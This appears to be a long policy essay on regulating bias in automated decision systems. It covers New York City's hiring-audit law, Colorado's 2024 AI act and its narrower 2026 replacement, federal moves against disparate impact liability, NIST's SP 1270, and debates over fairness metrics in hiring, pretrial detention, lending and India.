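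The city relied on complaints to find violations, though applicants rarely know enough to complain. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings from the law's first two years. City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and operators misdirected 75% of them.

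The department accepted most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new division for research and analytics, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine's early priorities also include pricing, subscriptions and workers' rights, so it is hard to predict how much of this effort will go into enforcing Local Law 144.

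### Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination

Colorado's 2024 act went further than New York City's law because it required companies to try to prevent discrimination as well as disclose information. It covered "high-risk" AI in areas such as employment, lending, housing and health care. Developers and the organisations using their systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful differences in treatment or impact.

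An organisation using such a system also needed a risk management programme and a yearly impact assessment. If it found that the system had discriminated, it had to tell the state's attorney general within 90 days.

The act gave legal weight to the NIST framework, which is otherwise voluntary. A company's risk programme had to be reasonable in light of that framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equally strict alternative. A company that discovered and corrected a violation through its own testing could defend itself by showing that it otherwise followed one of these.

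Under the duty of care, the employer in the hiring example would have had difficulty arguing that doing nothing was reasonable care once its tests showed that the tool missed one in three qualified applicants from group B and one in five from group A. In New York City, it would only have to publish the impact ratio.

Companies objected to the act's cost and complexity. Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but warned of a "complex compliance regime" and asked for changes. Legislators later delayed its start from February 1 to June 30, 2026. In April 2026 xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued to block the act, arguing among other things that it violated freedom of speech.

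The attorney general joined xAI in asking the court to pause enforcement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) quotes the resulting order, which barred enforcement until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. On May 14, 2026, Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The court's order also covered any replacement passed in that session, so an unresolved request from xAI could also delay enforcement of the new law.

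### What Colorado kept and dropped

| | 2024 act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Reasonable care | None |
| Risk programme and impact assessment | Required | Not required |
| Credit for following the NIST framework | Yes | No |
| Notice that a company uses a tool | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation after an unfavourable decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Yes, but not of scores, predictions or opinions |
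| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to correct the problem |

The new law replaces the duty to look for patterns with rights for individuals. If the hiring tool rejected 600 applicants in Colorado, each would receive a plain description of the tool's role in the decision and could ask which kinds of data it used. But none would learn that the tool had selected half of group A and a quarter of group B, and the employer would not have to find out.

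Correction is similarly limited. An applicant could get a wrong employment date corrected, but not the score calculated from it, and could not challenge the managers' ratings that the developer used to train the tool.

The standard for human review is stricter than in many oversight policies. The reviewer must have training, authority to change the decision, and enough information to understand the output. They must also consider the primary evidence instead of defaulting to the system's answer. These conditions directly address automation bias, but when a reviewer agrees with a tool, it will be hard to prove that they did so by default.

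A company has to provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the statute does not define. If 150 of the 600 rejected applicants asked for a review, and each took 20 minutes, the employer would need 50 hours of a trained person's time. A large company could easily spare the time, but a small one might call it unreasonable.

The state's existing law against discrimination still applies, and the Colorado General Assembly now requires courts hearing some claims under it to divide fault between the developer and the organisation that used the tool. Neither can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination, except for a developer whose customer used the tool in a way the developer had not intended. Complying with the new law is no defence to a discrimination claim.

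Legislators gave the state's law department $46,190 for enforcement in the first year, assuming it would need the equivalent of 0.4 of a full-time employee.

Much depends on the attorney general's rules, which the statute requires by January 1, 2027. An interim draft of October 6, 2026 would presume that a tool influenced a decision if someone reviewed the tool's output about a person and then made a decision consistent with it. A company could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the reviewer had independently examined substantial information.

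*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objected that this presumption confuses correlation with causation. A careful reviewer who agrees with an accurate tool for independent reasons would trigger it. The objection is fair, and if human review never changed a company's obligations, the company would have less reason to pay for it. But outsiders can't see why a reviewer agreed. If the state had to prove influence in every case, a company could escape the law by calling its tool advisory, as employers can in New York City.

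The draft would also let people see their final score or rank and require companies to name their data sources. Crenshaw warned that this could expose trade secrets and help fraudsters work out how a model scores people, and asked for at least 12 months to comply. The attorney general's office offered only to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". That promise does not bind future decisions, and accidental bias, the usual kind in hiring software, will probably not be an early priority.

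A few state rules still concern outcomes. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or to use postcodes as a proxy for one. California's employment regulations allow courts in discrimination cases to consider whether and how well an employer tested a tool for bias. Colorado's 2026 law leaves in place a separate statute that prohibits unfair discrimination by insurers that use algorithms.

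### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On April 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order required federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority and to review the regulations that allowed them. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had already removed its 2023 guidance on automated hiring tools from its website. After the order, it told staff to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. Its 2026 opinion against the Uniform Guidelines, and the proposal to rescind them, followed the same policy.

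An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers and applicants can still sue employers for disparate impact, which Congress wrote into employment law in 1991. But they have lost the help of the EEOC, the federal agency best placed to investigate because it can demand an employer's records on all applicants, when a rejected applicant sees only their own case.

The administration also turned against state laws. On December 11, 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He singled out Colorado's act, which he said might "force AI models to produce false results". The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit in April 2026 and argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It objected, among other things, that the act's definition of discrimination exempted efforts to increase diversity.

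### Accurate results and unjustified exclusion

The administration argues that employers who fear a lawsuit over every gap between groups will start to count people by race and sex, even when they have done nothing wrong. Proving that a test is valid is expensive, and it is often cheaper to adjust the results until the groups look similar.

If the employer's labels are correct, even a tool that made no mistakes about groups A and B would have an impact ratio of 0.60. To reach 0.80, the employer would have to interview 40 unqualified people from B or deny interviews to 75 qualified people from A because of their ethnic group.

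New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of its firefighters' promotion exams because no Black candidate had scored high enough for immediate promotion. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that the city had illegally discriminated against the candidates who had earned promotion. People who object to decisions like the city's can reasonably say that they are defending equal treatment, and that a developer who changes correct predictions to satisfy a ratio makes the system less accurate.

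Civil rights advocates reply that disparate impact law allows unequal results when there is a good reason for them. In the leading case, *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a North Carolina power company required a high school diploma for its better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. Employees without diplomas were already doing those jobs well, and the company had not shown that the requirement was related to the work. The Supreme Court ruled against the company without finding that it had adopted the rule in order to discriminate.

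That reasoning matters more with software, because a model can exclude people without anyone intending it. The hiring tool marks applicants down for employment gaps, which are more common among the women. If gaps do not predict poor work, the employer loses good candidates and women lose jobs. A law that forbids only deliberate discrimination gives the employer no reason to check.

Each side is right about some cases, often depending on whether the labels are accurate. If managers had wrongly recorded 60 qualified people in B as unqualified, a perfect tool would have an impact ratio of 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold without any adjustment. In that case, selecting more people from B could make the tool more accurate. Colorado's original act might have pushed a company to discover such an error, or to adjust its results without looking for one. Legislators replaced the act so early that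 there is no evidence of which would have been more common.

### Rules on "woke AI"

The federal government has adopted its own bias rule, but with a different meaning of bias. An executive order of July 23, 2025 on "woke AI" directs agencies to buy only large language models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires accuracy and honesty about uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids developers to build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order gives the example of an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings.

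The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as the main threat to accuracy. It lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that it classes as ideology and says developers should not incorporate. SP 1270, published by a federal agency, had advised developers to look for both, as forms of human and systemic bias.

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued purchasing guidance that requires agencies to write the two principles into contracts for language models. Agencies must also ask vendors for documents such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of how the model works, and give users a way to report output that breaks the principles. Like the NIST framework and the draft European standards, the guidance sets no numerical test of neutrality.

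Checking for favouritism requires many of the same methods whichever group a model favours. The administration would presumably object to the preference for women and Black candidates that Karvonen and Marks found in language models using a standard tool of fairness research.

### The NIST framework and the fate of SP 1270

In its AI Action Plan, also published on July 23, 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk management framework. NIST's web page for the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) repeats this instruction and says a revised version is "in progress". Version 1.0 remains the available text until NIST publishes the revision.

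An edit that removed only the listed terms could be small. The clearest target is a provision in the Govern function that gives priority to workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. MEASURE 2.11, which covers the evaluation of fairness and bias by organisations, contains none of the terms. A broader revision could also remove the Playbook's advice to consult affected groups and consider past discrimination, and with it much of what the framework adopted from SP 1270. The description of AI systems as "inherently socio-technical" could remain after either revision, because it applies equally to accidents, security and poor design.

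The instruction does not mention SP 1270, and the notice on NIST's page does not withdraw it, so it still appears to be voluntary guidance, as it was in 2022. Withdrawing it would remove the fullest official account of how institutions and people contribute to bias, but would not relieve any company of a legal duty.

Schwartz and colleagues presented SP 1270 as a first step towards more detailed guidance, and NIST delivered some of that guidance through the framework, the Playbook, the generative AI profile and the ARIA programme. In 2022 NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence described a project on bias in consumer credit decisions, meant to produce practical guidance for lenders. The project does not appear to have produced a finished guide, and NIST has not produced the standard on bias that the title of SP 1270 anticipated.

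## Objections to the socio-technical approach

Unlike the federal case against disparate impact, which targets one legal doctrine, other objections apply to the socio-technical approach itself. Critics can argue that it counts too many things as bias, turns questions of power into questions of management, undervalues accurate prediction, and assumes an American social context.

### Whether any system could pass

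In one chart, Schwartz and colleagues name 51 kinds of bias (three systemic, 24 statistical and 24 human) and add that the list is not exhaustive. If an employer's habits, a recruiter's haste and a developer's choice of variables all count, anyone who looks long enough will find bias in any system, and no test result could show that a system is unbiased. Even if a tool were fair, 51 independent tests at the 5% level would have a 93% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

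Some definitions are even broader. Emory and Grossman, in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice*, cite a 2022 ISO definition of bias as a "systematic difference in treatment" of some objects, people or groups compared with others. Under this definition, anything that sorts people is biased, including a hiring tool that forwards qualified applicants and rejects unqualified ones.

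The objection is awkward for Schwartz and colleagues because they criticise AI development for a similar fault. They mention a comparison between AI and "cargo cult science", the physicist Richard Feynman's name for work that looks like science but does not follow its method, and say that hypotheses should be testable.

They answer that no AI system can reach zero risk of bias, so an organisation should manage the risk instead of certifying that it has gone. This works if the organisation turns each suspected bias into a separate claim that could prove false. The work trial in the employer's bias profile does this, because the employer must withdraw the tool if five or more of the 50 rejected applicants do well. If 60 of the 260 people in that pool are qualified, the trial will miss the problem less than 1% of the time. If only five are qualified, it will raise a false alarm about once in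 4,500 trials, so the ratings could pass.

The approach's breadth also helps to find bias that a check of the code alone would miss. Schwartz and colleagues describe a field test of an advertisement for careers in science and technology. The advertiser wanted to reach women, but over 20% more men than women saw it. Advertising to women costs more because they make more of the decisions about household purchases, and the algorithm that placed the advertisement was keeping costs down.

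The objection is valid against the bare claim that a system "is biased". Anyone who makes that claim should say which bias they mean, whom it harms and what result would prove them wrong. This is hardest with systemic bias. An employer can compare ratings with work trials, but deciding whether managers hand out assignments unfairly requires judging who deserved them.

### Questions of power

"Bias" suggests a fault in something otherwise acceptable. Mike Zajko, the sociologist who objected to NIST's first draft, had already questioned the term in *Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020). He argues that sociologists have long had more specific terms and theories for what AI researchers call bias, and that anyone worried about it should first understand how societies reproduce inequality. In the hiring example, a developer would ask how far the ratings understate women's ability, and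 a sociologist would also ask who hands out the assignments and why the women cannot change that.

A search for bias can miss other harms, as a case from India shows. *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021) describes "human efficiency trackers", fitted with a camera, a microphone and GPS, that sanitation workers had to wear in cities such as Panchkula and Nagpur. The workers were Dalits, whom the caste system treats as lowest. Some women avoided toilets for fear of the camera, and critics said the devices gave more power to supervisors from dominant castes. The women would be no better off even if a test found the tracker equally accurate for every worker.

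SP 1270 partly answers this objection. Schwartz and colleagues want organisations to ask whether a problem needs technology at all, and to reject systems that are flawed, unscientific, predatory towards users or oversold. The tracker may avoid rejection on these grounds, because it may work as advertised and its user is the supervisor. Only three of the 51 biases they list are systemic. They mainly advise the organisation that wants the system, and they recommend consulting the people it affects but do not give those people a veto.

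A better reply is that evidence of bias can help people who want to stop a system. Sambasivan and colleagues credit evidence that face recognition is unfair, together with organised pressure, for bans and moratoria in the United States. But if the case against police face recognition rests on unequal error rates, a vendor can answer it with a more accurate algorithm, which will give the police a more effective means of surveillance.

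The objection largely holds. Bias research can help a system's opponents, but guidance written for the organisation that wants the system will seldom persuade that organisation to give it up.

### When fairness rules hurt the people they protect

The crude form of the accuracy objection is that algorithms cannot be biased. The retired computer scientist Pedro Domingos called them "mathematically incapable of bias" in an op-ed quoted in the blog post *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms* (2020). The algorithm that used health costs as a measure of need is a counterexample.

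Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, make a more careful argument. Suppose a court must decide whom to detain before trial. Let *r* be the chance that a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, *b* the value of preventing that crime, and *c* the cost of detaining someone. Detention is worthwhile when

*r* × *b* ≥ *c*, or *r* ≥ *c* / *b*.

Corbett-Davies and Goel would usually apply one risk cut-off to everyone, using the most accurate estimates available, even if those take race or sex into account. A court willing to detain four people to prevent one crime, for example, would detain anyone whose estimated risk is at least 25%. Taking sex into account would avoid the error in the COMPAS scores, which overstated women's risk.

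In the COMPAS data from Broward County, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences, so a single cut-off gives Black defendants a higher false positive rate. The least harmful way to equalise the rates is a cut-off of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (One sentence in the paper reverses these figures, but the argument only works in this order.) The court would then detain some white defendants whose risk it considers acceptable and release some Black defendants whose risk it considers too high. Most victims of violent crime know their attacker, so much of the added danger would fall on Black communities.

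A falling false positive rate can also hide harm. Suppose a court detains 100 of the 400 Black defendants who would not have reoffended, a false positive rate of 25%. Police then start making arrests for minor drug offences and arrest another 100 Black people who would not have reoffended either, all of whom the court releases. The rate drops to 20%, although no one is better off and 100 more people have been arrested.

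Hardt and colleagues argued that requiring equal error rates encourages better data. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that it can encourage worse data instead. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, their model scored 0.76 at ranking Black defendants by risk and 0.75 at ranking white ones. They could equalise the false positive rates by discarding information about Black defendants until the score for that group fell to 0.57. A failed 2019 Idaho bill would have required equal error rates in pretrial tools.

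Lending has a similar problem. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) points out that a fairness rule may push a bank to lend to people who are likely to default. If a borrower gains 10 units from a loan they repay and loses 30 from a default, a loan with a 60% chance of repayment leaves them 6 units worse off on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6).

An expanded version of the paper, by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), adds a simulation of a million college applicants competing for 250,000 places. The simulation tests five formal definitions of fairness, including counterfactual fairness. For every class the college could admit under any of these definitions, there was another it could have admitted that was both more diverse and better prepared.

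### What the accuracy argument assumes

The argument for a single cut-off depends on accurate labels. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this and call errors in recorded outcomes "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning". They prefer to predict violent crime because arrests for it seem less racially skewed than drug arrests. The employer in the hiring example has only managers' ratings, so a single cut-off would keep excluding any qualified people whom managers had marked as unqualified. Equal selection rates do not depend on the labels, and Mittelstadt and colleagues consider them justified in hiring, lending and education when past data are likely to reflect prejudice.

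Scores can also discriminate even when they are calibrated. If half the loan applicants in a neighbourhood have a 90% chance of repaying and half have a 50% chance, a bank that looks only at postcodes will give them all a score of 70%, which is correct on average. If the bank requires 80%, it will refuse them all, including those with a 90% chance of repaying. A bank could do this deliberately to exclude Black applicants, or by accident because it never collected better information.

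This objection applies mainly to fairness formulas, which proponents of the socio-technical approach also distrust. Schwartz and colleagues say that fairness "cannot be reduced to a concise mathematical definition", and Selbst and colleagues warned of the formalism trap. Corbett-Davies and colleagues advise designers to study the consequences in each setting, choose the predicted outcome carefully and collect better data. SP 1270 gives similar advice.

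Gaps between groups can remain even when an algorithm's predictions are accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel think it is misleading to call an algorithm unfair for accurately identifying existing patterns. But Schwartz and colleagues argue that AI can be "perfectly accurate and still contribute to harmful outcomes". Both claims can be true, because decisions based on an algorithm may widen a gap that the algorithm did not cause.

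### Whether algorithms make discrimination easier to prove

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that algorithms can help expose discrimination. A manager who rejected a woman may lie about the reason or not know it, but an investigator can rerun an algorithm with one detail of her application changed, and can see which outcome its developers trained it to predict. If a police force trains a hiring tool to predict arrests, for example, the tool will favour officers who make many arrests over those who get on well with the community, but the choice to predict arrests will be on record for others to question.

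They also argue that an algorithm can sometimes correct for prejudice if it is given an applicant's race. Suppose teachers write weaker recommendation letters for Black pupils than for equally able white ones. A tool that uses race can learn that Black students do better at college than their letters suggest, and adjust for it. This depends on fair college grades. If lecturers mark Black students down as much as the teachers did, the grades will match the letters and the tool will not correct for the prejudice. The hiring tool has the same problem because the outcome it predicts is a manager's opinion.

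Kleinberg and colleagues make their main claim on the condition that companies store the training data and the algorithm's objective and make them available for inspection. Without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. New York City's audits fall well short of this condition because they need only report ratios. The argument also leaves out systems that retrain constantly, such as those for online advertising, because their developers may keep no record of earlier versions. Such a system probably delivered the careers advertisement that too few women saw.

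The socio-technical approach has more difficulty answering the objection that compares algorithms with people. Kleinberg and colleagues cite an estimate that if an algorithm ranked defendants by risk, New York could in principle jail 42% fewer people before trial with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic people made up nine in ten jail inmates, so they would benefit most. But the estimate assumes that judges would follow the ranking, and judges in Kentucky overrode a risk score more often to the disadvantage of Black defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that such overrides at least leave a record.

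Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that software is more consistent than people, and that it can be accurate and fair in well-defined settings, but they spend much more time on its faults. An organisation that follows their advice could reject a biased tool and keep a more biased manager. In Denmark, by contrast, Jobindex's recruiters selected women at a rate closer to men's than the AI did. This part of the objection is valid because an organisation can't assume in advance whether the tool or the people will be more biased. It should measure the process that the tool would replace before judging the tool.

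### Caste, religion and language

Much of the research behind the approach comes from the United States, and so do SP 1270's legal examples. Sambasivan and colleagues reviewed the 138 papers that the main conference on fairness in computing published in 2019 and 2020. Only a handful mentioned a non-Western country, and only one discussed such a country in any depth.

The researchers, who worked at Google, interviewed 36 activists, lawyers, computer scientists and other experts on marginalised communities in India, and studied news reports and policy documents. The groups that matter in India include castes, religions and language groups as well as men and women. Proxies work differently too. A surname can reveal caste or religion. A postcode often reveals less than in an American city, because slums and expensive houses stand side by side. One interviewee said a motorbike is a nuisance in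 Mumbai but a sign of wealth in a village.

More basically, a record may not describe the person it names. Women often borrow phones, and male heads of household answer surveys on their behalf. Women have also taken out loans in male relatives' names to avoid bias in credit scoring. If a lender's records show 200 loans to men, for example, women may have taken out 50 of them. If the men repaid 120 of their 150 loans and the women repaid 48 of their 50, the records would put men's repayment rate at 84% instead of 80%, and the women's repayments would not count toward their own credit histories. Every measure that compares groups using these records would contain the same error.

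Adding local data does not necessarily help. Police stations in eight Indian states used a Western face recognition system that its supplier had retrained on photos of Indian film stars. Film stars are mostly fair-skinned, so the new data did not represent the public either.

The remedies also depend on institutions. American researchers could expose biased products partly because they had public datasets, active journalists and companies that sometimes responded. Several interviewees said that Indian users had little chance of redress. One described a blind passenger who wanted to pay electronically for a ride, but the driver insisted on cash and left, and there was no way to report him. An appeals process like the one SP 1270 recommends is of little use to people who cannot read the notice or find anyone to complain to.

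This evidence is limited because the interviewees were experts who mostly were not speaking about their own treatment, and the researchers did not measure how often any of these problems occurs. Some details, such as the estimate that half the population lacked internet access, describe India in about 2020.

Defenders of the socio-technical approach can answer that its three categories of bias do not name any particular group. Caste discrimination by an employer is systemic bias, a dataset without rural women has a statistical bias, and an engineer's caste prejudice is a human bias. Schwartz and colleagues also say that racial categories vary between places and over time. The three categories of bias transfer to new settings, but each setting needs its own list of groups, proxies, fairness measure and means of complaint.

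India's constitution provides for reservations, a fairness measure that American law mostly rules out. These quotas for Dalits, indigenous peoples and other disadvantaged groups can set aside between 30% and 80% of places, depending on the policy. Nearly all the interviewees mentioned them as a possible basis for fair algorithms. If a 40% reservation for group B applied to the hiring tool's 400 interviews, the employer would have to interview 160 people from B instead of 100. The employer could do this simply by using separate cut-offs, which American employers can hardly ever do lawfully. A reservation also sets a public figure, whereas NIST, ISO and IEEE let each organisation choose its own limit.
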